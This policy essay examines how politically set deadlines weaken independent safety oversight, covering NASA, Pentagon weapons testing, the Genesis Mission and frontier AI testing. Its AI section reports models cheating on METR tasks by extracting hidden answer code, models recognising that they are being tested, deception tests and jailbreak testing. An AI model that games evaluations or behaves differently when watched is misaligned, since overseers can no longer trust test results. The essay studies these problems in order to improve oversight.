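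The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel has influence because it reports to Congress as well as to NASA's administrator under a 2005 law, and because it holds public meetings every quarter. Its members also observe NASA's decisions directly and talk to employees and contractors, according to the panel's *Annual Report for 2024* (2025).

The panel's record is mixed. Before the Challenger accident, it looked into the shuttle's brakes, spare parts and booster nozzles, but the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found no sign that the panel had examined the booster joints. The commission thought that a panel with such broad duties could not be expected to catch everything.

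In 1996 the panel concluded that NASA had not created unacceptable risks by handing shuttle operations to a single contractor. Three years later, after several close calls, another review team found that the program was using past success to justify greater risks.

The panel does better on questions that stay open for years, such as the number of first-time operations in the Artemis landing. NASA reduced that number, though perhaps not because of the panel. A part-time panel would have been of little use on the night before Challenger's launch.

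### Test offices that report to the legislature

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has more formal power than NASA's safety panel. Congress created the office in 1983, after scandals over poorly tested weapons such as the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam.

Under Title 10 of the U.S. Code, a major weapon can't begin operational testing until the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation has approved the test plan in writing, including its funding. The director then reports whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. Congress receives the same text as the defense secretary, who may add comments but can't edit it.

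The Pentagon may not decide to go beyond low-rate production until Congress has the report, but the report doesn't have to be favorable. In early 2024 the director found serious shortcomings in the F-35 fighter, and a month later the Pentagon approved full-rate production, Defense Daily reported.

The defense secretary can also weaken the office by shrinking it. In May 2025 Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts, which he said would save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025). He argued that the office duplicated other work and slowed weapons delivery. The military services run most of the tests themselves. Former officials said the cuts might reduce the quality of the office's second opinions without affecting safety, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025).

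GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) is the best evidence of what happened next.

| | Before the cuts | Just after | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian positions in the office | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Weapons programs on its oversight list | 265 | 173 | Not reported |

According to some accounts, the office had 126 authorized positions before the cuts. Based on the table's figures, it had about three programs per position before the cuts and nearly six just afterward, even though the list of programs was a third shorter.

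Staff told GAO that they had to oversee more programs, some in fields they did not know. They thought troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. The staff had just seen colleagues lose their jobs, which may have influenced their views, and GAO did not trace a fault in any particular weapon to the cuts. But they were also best placed to know which checks they had stopped doing.

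The military services can also bypass the office by using faster acquisition routes. Staff worried that the services would use the "middle tier," a route for fielding weapons within about five years, to avoid some legally required tests. By February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier programs, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*.

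The Pentagon then made the office's work harder for outsiders to follow by removing the annual test reports from public view in the summer of 2026. An official said adversaries could use AI to assemble a profile of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The danger is plausible, but some of the reports had been public for years, and the law requires an unclassified version for Congress. In mid-August the watchdog group POGO found that the Pentagon had removed only the links and that the files were still on the website.

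Congress had already responded to the cuts by requiring the defense secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job. In an August 2026 letter, two Democratic members of Congress complained that the Pentagon was not complying and had never produced an analysis to justify the cuts (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

### Fixed terms and protection from dismissal

Officials can refuse a president's deadline more safely if the president can't fire them for it. The director of Naval Reactors serves for at least eight years, the length of two presidential terms. For about 90 years, Congress could also protect members of some commissions more strongly by letting the president remove them only for causes such as neglect of duty.

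The Supreme Court largely ended this on June 29, 2026. President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, without giving such a cause. The Court ruled 6–3 that he could, reasoning that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove the people who use it.

The same day, the Supreme Court upheld the Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal without cause, because of the central bank's distinct history. Similar protections at dozens of other agencies are now legally doubtful, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

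The ruling changes less for launches than it might seem, because NASA's administrator, the FDA's commissioner and the Pentagon's test director never had legal protection from being fired at will. The law requires only that the president tell Congress the reasons for removing the test director. The FDA kept to its vaccine rule in 2020 even though Trump could have fired its commissioner at any time. Members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did have legal protection, but Trump had already fired one, Christopher Hanson, in 2025.

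The Court did not decide whether a president can directly dismiss officials appointed by agency heads, and its reasoning may also affect the job protections of ordinary civil servants. That could matter more, because NASA's technical authorities are agency engineers who rank well below presidential appointees.

Congress can still write voting rules that make safety requirements hard to waive. Suppose a five-member commission, with three members from the president's party, needs four votes to grant a waiver. At least one member of the other party must then agree, and if the president fires both members of that party, the remaining three can't grant the waiver. The four-vote rule would have to exclude decisions to stop a launch, because the remaining three couldn't stop one either.

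### Dates that move by rule

A program can also tie its launch date to an event. For example, an agency might promise to open a system 60 days after it passes its last full test. If the test fails and the repair and retest take three months, the date moves back three months without anyone having to ask for a delay. This removes the problem Columbia's managers had, that nobody wanted to be the one to say NASA would be late.

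The law on weapons testing requires the Pentagon to complete certain tests before it approves full-rate production. The rule worked for the F-35 in that the decision, planned for 2019, was delayed until 2024 because the tests were not finished until 2023. Its main weakness is that it allowed large numbers of aircraft to be built in the meantime. The manufacturer delivered nearly 1,000 under the label of low-rate production.

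The law also allows the military to start using a weapon before the director has reported on it. In 2017 Congress explicitly extended the production limit to missile defense, but that limit would not stop the Pentagon from declaring part of Golden Dome operational in 2028.

A rule for postponing a launch must also be controlled by someone who does not want to keep the original date. On the space shuttle, the same manager imposed and then waived the launch constraint on the booster seals.

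Leaders who insist on a calendar date can at least promise a window of several days. Suppose weather and minor faults allow a launch on 60 percent of days. A team that has promised a single day will miss it 40 percent of the time. With five independent chances, it will miss all of them only about 1 percent of the time (0.4^5), so it can turn down a doubtful day with little risk of missing the window. The pressure to accept a doubtful day returns toward the end of the window, and a window doesn't help if the program is six months late.

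### Objections to insulating the decision

James Burnham, a lawyer who served in both Trump administrations, argues that an independent agency is a contradiction because every part of the government must belong to one of its three branches. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports his view alongside Slaughter's reply that independence lets officials base decisions on the facts. A democratic argument also supports Burnham's view, since voters can punish a president who takes a foolish risk but can't remove an engineer who blocks a worthwhile program.

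This is a good argument against giving engineers an absolute veto, but most of these arrangements don't give them one. Griffin overruled two senior officials in 2006, and everyone knew who had made the decision. Leaders escape responsibility more easily when they set a date and their subordinates quietly accept the risks needed to meet it, because voters can't hold anyone accountable for risks they never hear about.

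Independent officials may also be too cautious. People are likely to blame them for an accident they allowed but not for the benefits lost to a delay, whereas an agency with a deadline has the opposite incentive. Former defense officials accepted that a smaller test office could speed up the fielding of weapons but feared losing an "honest broker," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. Delay can do great harm, as with COVID-19 vaccines, so extra caution makes most sense where a failure can't be repaired.

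A different criticism is that many independent bodies are independent only in name. At the time of the Challenger accident, NASA's chief engineer was responsible for safety across the agency and had a staff of 20. Only two of them worked on the shuttle's reliability and quality, one for a quarter of his time and the other for a tenth. In 1990 GAO found that safety offices at NASA's centers still got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to check.

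Lack of access to information can hamper a test office as much as lack of money. The Pentagon's test office lost access to its test data for about two months in 2025 because Hegseth had ended support from the contractor that managed it. The law also requires each weapons program to pay for its own operational tests, which gives managers of an overspent program a reason to want fewer of them.

Separate funding helps, but an office that has it still depends on officials higher up. The defense secretary could cut the test office's staff, even though no program manager could have done so.

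The hardest problem is that a deadline affects a program long before the go/no-go decision. The Columbia Board disagreed with NASA's belief that readiness reviews shielded launches from outside pressure, because by the time of a review the schedule had already influenced staffing, data analysis and the way people reported problems. An independent official who first sees a program at that stage can judge only the evidence others had time to collect.

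An obvious solution is to involve independent people when the schedule and the criteria are set. The Pentagon does this to some extent, since its test director approves test plans. But GAO found in December 2025 that the policies covering most of the Pentagon's weapons spending largely left out early involvement by testers.

### What independence can protect

Independent officials are most useful when someone already knows about a danger but isn't being heard. If a technical authority had joined the call on the night before Challenger's launch, the engineers' objection would probably have reached the senior managers who never heard it. An independent office might not have helped in Columbia's case, because its staff could have been as used to foam damage as the program's own engineers and accepted it too.

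Independence also cannot make up for work that nobody has done. A week before HealthCare.gov opened, a CMS official warned that it had not met its security requirements. An official with more authority might have kept the site closed, but by then the missing tests could not have been done without a delay. If a program keeps its launch date fixed and leaves little slack in its schedule, its safety officials will repeatedly have to choose between approving something untested and breaking a president's promise. Few people will choose to break the promise every time, even if their jobs are secure.

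## Government AI programs with politically set dates

President Trump gave the Energy Department 270 days to demonstrate a new AI platform for scientific research. On day 240, July 22, 2026, the department played a video of the platform to an audience in Washington. It is unclear whether this met the requirement, because Trump's order asked for an "initial operating capability" without defining the term.

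### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on November 24, 2025. The White House's *Executive Order 14363* (2025) compares its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The Energy Department runs it through its 17 national laboratories. The department's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) gives the mission's goal as doubling the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

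The platform is meant to connect supercomputers, scientific data, AI models and automated laboratories. Suppose a researcher wants a magnet that uses less rare-earth metal. An AI model trained on past experiments could suggest a thousand compounds, and a supercomputer could simulate them to find the best 20. An automated laboratory would then make and measure those 20, and the results would be added to the data to improve the next round of suggestions.

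The Genesis Mission is a science platform, not a state project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual task as well as people can. Users reach the most advanced general models through a gateway, and the Department of Energy's own modeling work concentrates on science and engineering. Some of the work sounds more ambitious, such as a consortium's plan to build "self-improving" models for scientific fields, which received a $30 million award (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). By comparison, AI companies have invested more than $100 billion in new data centers, according to IFP, a Washington think tank that has studied the program.

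The Department of Energy's recent announcements make the program easy to misread because they call AI "super intelligence," a term that usually means a hypothetical AI far more capable than people. Trump ordered federal agencies to make this change in late September 2026. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) therefore applies the term to projects on enzyme design and geothermal reservoirs, which are much like the work the department was calling AI in July.

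### Seven deadlines

The order set seven deadlines for the first year, six counted from the day Trump signed it and one from the delivery of the first list.

| Deadline | Date | What was due |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | January 23, 2026 | A list of at least 20 scientific challenges, sent to the president's science adviser |
| 30 days after that list | By February 22 | An expanded list |
| 90 days | February 22 | An inventory of available computing resources |
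| 120 days | March 24 | A first selection of data and models, and a plan for adding more data securely |
| 240 days | July 22 | A review of robotic laboratories |
| 270 days | August 21 | A demonstration of the platform's "initial operating capability" for at least one challenge |
| 1 year | November 24 | A report to the president |

The order contains no engineering reason for these intervals. August 21 fell 74 days before the midterm elections, but no public document links the two dates, and any nine-month deadline set in late November would fall at about that time. The president clearly chose the deadline, but there is only weak reason to suspect an electoral motive.

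Trump also worded the 270-day deadline less strictly than the others. The energy secretary only had to "seek to demonstrate" the capability, "subject to available appropriations." The secretary would arguably comply even if a sincere attempt failed or a lack of money delayed it.

Money was a constraint because the order provided none. The department announced $320 million in awards two weeks later, but Zhang noted that some came from competitions it had opened in 2024. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that Congress later rejected a $1.2 billion request for the department's AI and quantum office. Companies had promised $2.5 billion, much of it as computing time and access to models. Darío Gil, who directs the program, told Wilkinson, "there's no doubt we're limited."

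The department had 60 days to send its list of challenges to the science adviser. Zhang (2026) reported that the department published the list of 26 challenges on day 80, but the deadline didn't apply to publication.

### What the department had shown by August 21

Gil planned from the start to release the platform in pieces. In January 2026, according to FedScoop's *Energy official says agency will deliver Genesis Mission goals*, he promised results "on an ongoing basis" instead of a finished product after three years. He soon began calling the first release a minimum viable product, the simplest version people can use, which left plenty of room to cut scope. The department had promised that the complete platform would be the most powerful scientific instrument ever built, but the order set no date for completing it.

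The July video showed how a user would sign on once to reach resources at many institutions, then choose an AI model and start work without waiting for a purchase. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reports that the demonstration came after several delays and false starts, and that some viewers were disappointed to see a recording. The department said that 278 newly chosen research teams would get access.

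A month earlier, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, had claimed the "first tangible demonstration of the platform." Its laboratories had used AI and two supercomputers to design a test vehicle called Aires Tide, and in May they dropped it twice from 32,000 feet over Utah. NNSA (2026) said the vehicle was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop than with traditional manufacturing, but did not publish the underlying figures. The flights tested a real vehicle, but they are weaker evidence about the platform, because weapons laboratories working with their own supercomputers don't need a shared system that outsiders can use.

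The department may have meant either event to satisfy the 270-day deadline. In military programs, "initial operating capability" usually means that the first users can operate a new system. A video of a platform that most of its users could not yet access would not meet that standard, although laboratory staff may already have been working with parts of it. The department also had 30 days left to give the teams access. GovCIO's *More agencies join Genesis Mission to further AI-enabled research*, published in August, describes the launch of the American Science Cloud, the shared service that connects the laboratories' computers and data. So the department probably had something operating by August 21. But neither NNSA's announcement nor FedScoop's report of the July event uses the term "initial operating capability", and without a definition almost any working component could qualify.

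### The security work beforehand

The order required the platform to meet federal standards for cybersecurity, classified information and supply chains, and required the department to vet the platform's users. It did not require anyone to test the AI models for dangerous capabilities before the demonstration.

Gil said early in 2026 that security testing had been part of the work from the first day. One team used AI to attack the system while another used AI to defend it, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* (2026). But Department of Energy slides from March show that a group of experts was still working out the plan for cybersecurity and user vetting. The group's progress by July is not public.

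Security matters more with a single sign-on, because one stolen account could open resources at several laboratories. CMS took a similar risk when it opened HealthCare.gov without finishing its security tests. There is no evidence that the 270-day deadline caused the department to skip a security test. The department had little reason to skip one, because it could meet the deadline with a demonstration to invited guests and admit outside users later.

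### Counting projects instead of results

By its first anniversary, the Genesis Mission had 297 research projects at 369 institutions and a new supercomputer called Lux, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). These figures mostly measure how much work has started. Few of the new projects could have produced a major discovery within months of winning an award.

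The department's list of challenges had also grown from 26 to 33. IFP had urged the department to keep only a few challenges and give each a measurable outcome, pointing out that the Manhattan Project had one goal. Some challenges already had one, such as halving the time needed to deploy a nuclear reactor. The order probably encouraged the long list, because it required an official to name at least 20 challenges within 60 days.

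The research awards have a better safeguard than the platform. Small teams get $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months and have to measure whether AI improves their work. After six months, or nine if they ask for an extension, the department decides whether they may compete for awards of $6 million to $15 million. However, the March slides set December 17, 2026, as the due date for those larger proposals. A team that started on July 22 would not reach its six-month decision until five weeks after those proposals were due. The department said it might move the date if awards started late.

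Gil has also set longer-term targets, including quantum computers that aren't error-prone by 2028 and commercially viable fusion plants in the 2030s, according to Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The quantum target falls in the last full year of Trump's term, but the fusion target and the goal of doubling scientific productivity fall well after the term ends. Gil calls the program "a decade-long endeavor," so the end of the presidency doesn't seem to have shaped the schedule as a whole.

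### Day counts in other AI orders

President Biden's AI order of October 30, 2023, used the same kind of deadline on a larger scale. A year later, the White House announced that agencies had completed all of the more than 100 actions due by then on schedule. Stanford University researchers who tracked the first deadlines could not confirm from public documents that agencies had met all of them.

Some of the work delivered on time was unfinished. On day 270, the government's AI Safety Institute published guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models, but as a draft for public comment. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Although its reports were on time, the order was no better protected from reversal than Biden's late rule on AI exports.

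Trump's order of June 2, 2026, set up tests of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. It told security agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and to decide which are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." AlgeriaTech News (2026) gives a 60-day deadline for that process, which would have been August 1. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that developers may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to selected partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

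The order therefore set a deadline for creating a test, not for releasing any model, and it expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Skadden, 2026) suggests that the voluntary arrangement could still become a foundation for stronger federal oversight.

Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of "super intelligence," his new name for AI, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. That period ended in late November. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that in early December the term was still confusing people and some agencies were still saying "AI."

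### Why presidents count in days

Counting deadlines from the signature helps because the staff who draft an order often don't know when the president will sign it. It also lets them put tasks in sequence. The Energy Department, for example, had to choose its challenges before it demonstrated a platform for one of them. Short deadlines also make officials start work while the president is still paying attention.

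The penalty for missing a deadline in these programs is mainly political. The Genesis order, like most executive orders, states that it creates no rights anyone can enforce in court. A president can fire an official who misses the date or quietly let it pass.

Deadlines set in days tend to produce documents because an agency can control when it finishes a document. Officials could meet six of the seven Genesis deadlines with a list, inventory, plan, review or report. An agency can shorten a report that is running late, but it can't make a failing experiment succeed by a set date. That may be why the only deadline for a working system was also the only one softened with "seek to."

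These documents can be useful. Nobody can connect the laboratories' computers without first taking an inventory, and errors in a rushed inventory can be corrected the following month. The main danger is that a president and the public will mistake a list of completed tasks for a working system.

### China's targets for 2027 and 2030

The Chinese government sets target years for its AI goals and ties many of them to its five-year plans. Its 2017 national AI plan set goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030, each the last year of a five-year plan. The plan called for China to become the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. In August 2025 the government added targets of more than 70 percent adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030.

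These targets don't require anyone to launch a particular system on a particular day, so they put little direct pressure on any one safety test. Their weakness is that "adoption" is loosely defined, so a local official who is short of the target can count a simple chatbot as an AI agent, much as an American official can meet a deadline with a demonstration.

### Proposals for a state AGI project

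In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI before China does, but did not name a completion date. In a widely read series of essays that year, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast that the US government would start some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

Congress has so far asked for a study. The defense law it passed in December 2025 requires the Pentagon to form a committee on the most advanced AI, including AGI, by April 1, 2026, and to report by January 31, 2027.

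As of December 2026, the US government has no publicly known project to build AGI, and so no official deadline for one. Private companies build the country's most capable models and decide when to release them. A secret government project is possible, but it would be hard to hide the computing power and the hundreds of specialists it would need.

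## How a fixed date would compress safety testing of frontier AI

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had 10 business days to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before Anthropic released it in September 2026 (METR, 2026). No politician had chosen the release date. If a president promised a frontier model by a certain day, testers could easily get even less time, because most testing comes after training and training can run late.

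### What testers do before a release

Companies describe their tests in a system card, a report they publish with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 covers the model's dangerous capabilities, its behavior and the safeguards against misuse.

Tests of dangerous capabilities measure whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. For Mythos 5.2, which followed in November, Anthropic had experts attempt difficult scientific tasks with the model's help. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. Each attempt takes only hours, but the company also needs time to recruit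 the experts, and the graders need time to read their work.

Behavioral tests check for deception and disobedience. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one that gives the model a broken search tool to see whether it misleads the user about the fault. Another gives the model a hard hacking problem and includes a planted security hole that it might be tempted to exploit.

Safeguard testers look for jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to help with something forbidden. OpenAI describes a cycle for GPT-6 Astra in which testers found jailbreaks, engineers fixed the weaknesses, and further tests confirmed that the old jailbreaks no longer worked. How long this takes depends on how many rounds the company is willing to run.

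Companies seldom publish how long their own tests take, so the best-documented times are those of outside evaluators. One evaluator, METR, received OpenAI's GPT-5 four weeks before its release in 2025, apparently the longest documented access to any recent model, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. METR later had 10 business days for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, on which it ran five tasks. Under the European Union's code of practice for such models, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

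Ten business days is half of that, but METR examined only how far the models could speed up AI research. It also relied on information from Anthropic, which for Mythos 5.1 included a questionnaire, an interview and scores on 212 benchmarks.

Evaluators can save time by starting before a model is finished, but the company can keep changing the model after they have finished testing. METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 date from September 23, almost seven weeks before METR published them, and METR later labeled the version it had tested "Model 3 Early."

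### Why these tests are easy to shorten

AI companies have no agreed passing score for safety tests. Anthropic describes its higher threshold for biological risk as a model that can replace rare expert talent, but doesn't define it by a score. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of this threshold. Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 also fell short, but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what higher score would have crossed the threshold.

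A deadline can influence the release decision when test results are uncertain. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI wrote that its early tests could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the highest level on the company's scale for hacking ability. A cautious company treats such a model as dangerous until further tests show otherwise. Officials who had promised a launch date would be tempted to assume it was safe until tests showed it was dangerous, as NASA managers did with the shuttle before both accidents.

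An AI model also has no physical parts that visibly fail. NASA's engineers could see soot behind Challenger's seals, although managers explained it away. The evidence about a model is mostly text, so signs of a problem can go unnoticed if nobody reads the transcripts.

Even a good result may mislead, because models can often tell when they are being tested. When Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during behavioral audits, it found signs in 43 percent of the transcripts that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36 percent. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objected that Anthropic had barely estimated how much this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. Measuring that would take more experiments, which a team with a fixed date might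 have to skip.

Results can also take a long time to interpret. METR summarizes a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

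METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it treated those attempts. Counting them as failures gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, leaving them out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust and concluded from other evidence that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. An official who needed a reassuring number before a deadline could have picked the 11-hour figure.

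### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a government promises to release a model on a fixed date, leaving 90 days for testing after training ends. Each round of testing, repairing and retesting takes 21 days, so there is time for four rounds. If training runs 60 days late and the government keeps the date, only 30 days remain, which is enough for one round.

Suppose also that the model starts with 16 serious faults and that each round removes half of those that remain.

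| | Original plan | After the 60-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| Days for testing | 90 | 30 |
| Complete rounds | 4 | 1 |
| Serious faults left at release | 1 | 8 |
| Outside evaluation of 20 business days (28 days) | Can start after the first round and leave time for repairs | Must start within 2 days, on the unrepaired model |

Testing time falls by two-thirds, but eight times as many faults remain. The remaining faults would also tend to be harder to find, since testers usually find the obvious ones first.

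Under the original plan, the outside evaluators could finish on day 49, and the engineers could use the fourth round to fix the problems the evaluators found. Under the shortened plan, the evaluators would report two days before the launch at the earliest, on a version of the model that the engineers had since changed. The government would have an independent evaluation to show the public but no time to act on it.

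The last rounds also catch faults that earlier repairs introduced. With only one round of testing, nobody would know whether the repairs held up for more than a few days.

The government could recover some of the time by testing in parallel or using more automated tests, but it can't speed up experts who need days to judge a result. Cutting the scope of the release would probably work better. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it sent questions on some risky topics to a weaker model. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the company set these safeguards conservatively in order to release the model "both safely and quickly," and that they affected fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. This approach protects against dangerous users, but it would help much less if the danger came from the model's own behavior.

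### Results that go out of date

A team with 30 days left might want to rely on tests of the previous model. A December 2026 result from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, shows why this is risky.

The institute had reported in April on the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It then built harder networks with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security, and its builders did not plant a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt to take over the network. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026). OpenAI's system cards for Sol and GPT-6 Astra are dated 69 days apart.

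Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the quickest in 5 hours 18 minutes at a cost of about $50. It also reports that the institute had turned off the model's safeguards against hacking, that no security team was defending the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The test therefore doesn't show that a member of the public could use Astra to break into a real company. But Sol had failed on the same network with its safeguards off too, so the lack of safeguards doesn't explain the difference between the models.

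An easier test would have hidden most of the change. The security company Irregular also tested both models, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates in simulated network attacks of 100 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 94 percent for Sol. Because Sol already scored 94 percent, its successor could score only slightly higher, even if it was much better.

Testers therefore have to keep building harder tests, and a 30-day window doesn't include time for that. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that the institute had expected Zero Energy to last "for a lot longer." METR had the same problem in June with Claude Mythos 5. It chose 38 of its hardest software tasks to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities, but they were too easy. METR wrote that finding the limit by testing alone would require developing harder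 tasks.

### Deadlines at AI companies

AI companies already work to commercial deadlines. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date in May. One employee said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

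The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days for evaluations that had once taken months. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4, and one of them said that they found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. The report relied heavily on unnamed people and did not trace any harm to a shortened test.

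In early 2026, Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time. Anthropic released the model without one and disclosed this in the system card. Apollo Research made that decision itself, so the case doesn't show that Anthropic refused to wait, but the model was still released before the evaluator had enough evidence to judge it.

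In two other cases the US government slowed a release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says that, at the government's request, the company first released the model only to a small group of trusted partners, on June 26. OpenAI opened it to the public 13 days later, on July 9. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the government wanted time to assess the model's capabilities. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their hacking ability.

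In the autumn, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and paused the general release of new frontier models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the training delay and that staff had used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic first sold shares to the public that same month, when investors might have been expected to want faster development.

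Commercial pressure can therefore shorten tests, but it doesn't always do so. Companies often announce a model only when they are ready to release it, so a delay may not break a public promise. A president who had named a date in a speech would break one by delaying.

### Whether a state project would wait longer

A government that built its own frontier model would have no shareholders and would not lose customers by waiting. Amodei warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can push AI companies into a race to the bottom. A state could also use secret knowledge about weapons in its tests. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who forecast a government AGI project in his 2024 essays, argued that a country with a clear lead could use part of that lead to work on safety.

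On the other view, the project would replace market pressure with a political deadline, such as the end of President Trump's term in January 2029. If the release slipped from January to February, the president would have left office before the launch, whereas a company with the same delay would lose a month of revenue.

The state would also be judging its own work. In June 2026 the government could ask OpenAI to wait because the delay did the president little harm. Officials would find it harder to ask the same of a project the president had promised to finish. A secret project might also exclude outside evaluators, although their independence is already limited. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR warned readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight.

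A state project would also face international competition. Amodei opposes a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and a government would probably feel that concern at least as strongly as a company.

A government AI project with no promised completion date might well allow more time for safety testing than a company would. If a president had publicly promised the system by the end of a term, the project would probably allow less time than a company, unless someone outside it could stop the launch.

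Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible," and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a widely read scenario in 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. If such advances come a year later than that, the most important safety tests so far would take place during the 2028 campaign. Many other forecasters expect AGI much later.

### Waiting periods set by rule

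If a waiting period starts when training ends, it starts later when training runs late, so the 60-day delay in the invented example would not reduce the time available for testing.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could extend the period. The wait, which Amodei compares to the control rod of a nuclear reactor, is meant to keep AI models from building better AI models faster than people can follow.

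At 21 days a round, 60 days would allow two rounds of testing and 90 days would allow four. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which is too short for one round, though it calls this an experiment and may lengthen it. The Straits Times saw the gap between 14 and 60 days as a sign of investor pressure on AI companies.

The rule restricts the use of a model for AI research but does not by itself delay a public release, so a president could still launch the model on the promised day. Amodei also wants mandatory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous releases, but in a state project the government would have to use that power on its own model.

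Most critics object that the waiting period is too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated its effects with the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate how long it would delay superintelligence.

| Wait for each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
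|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

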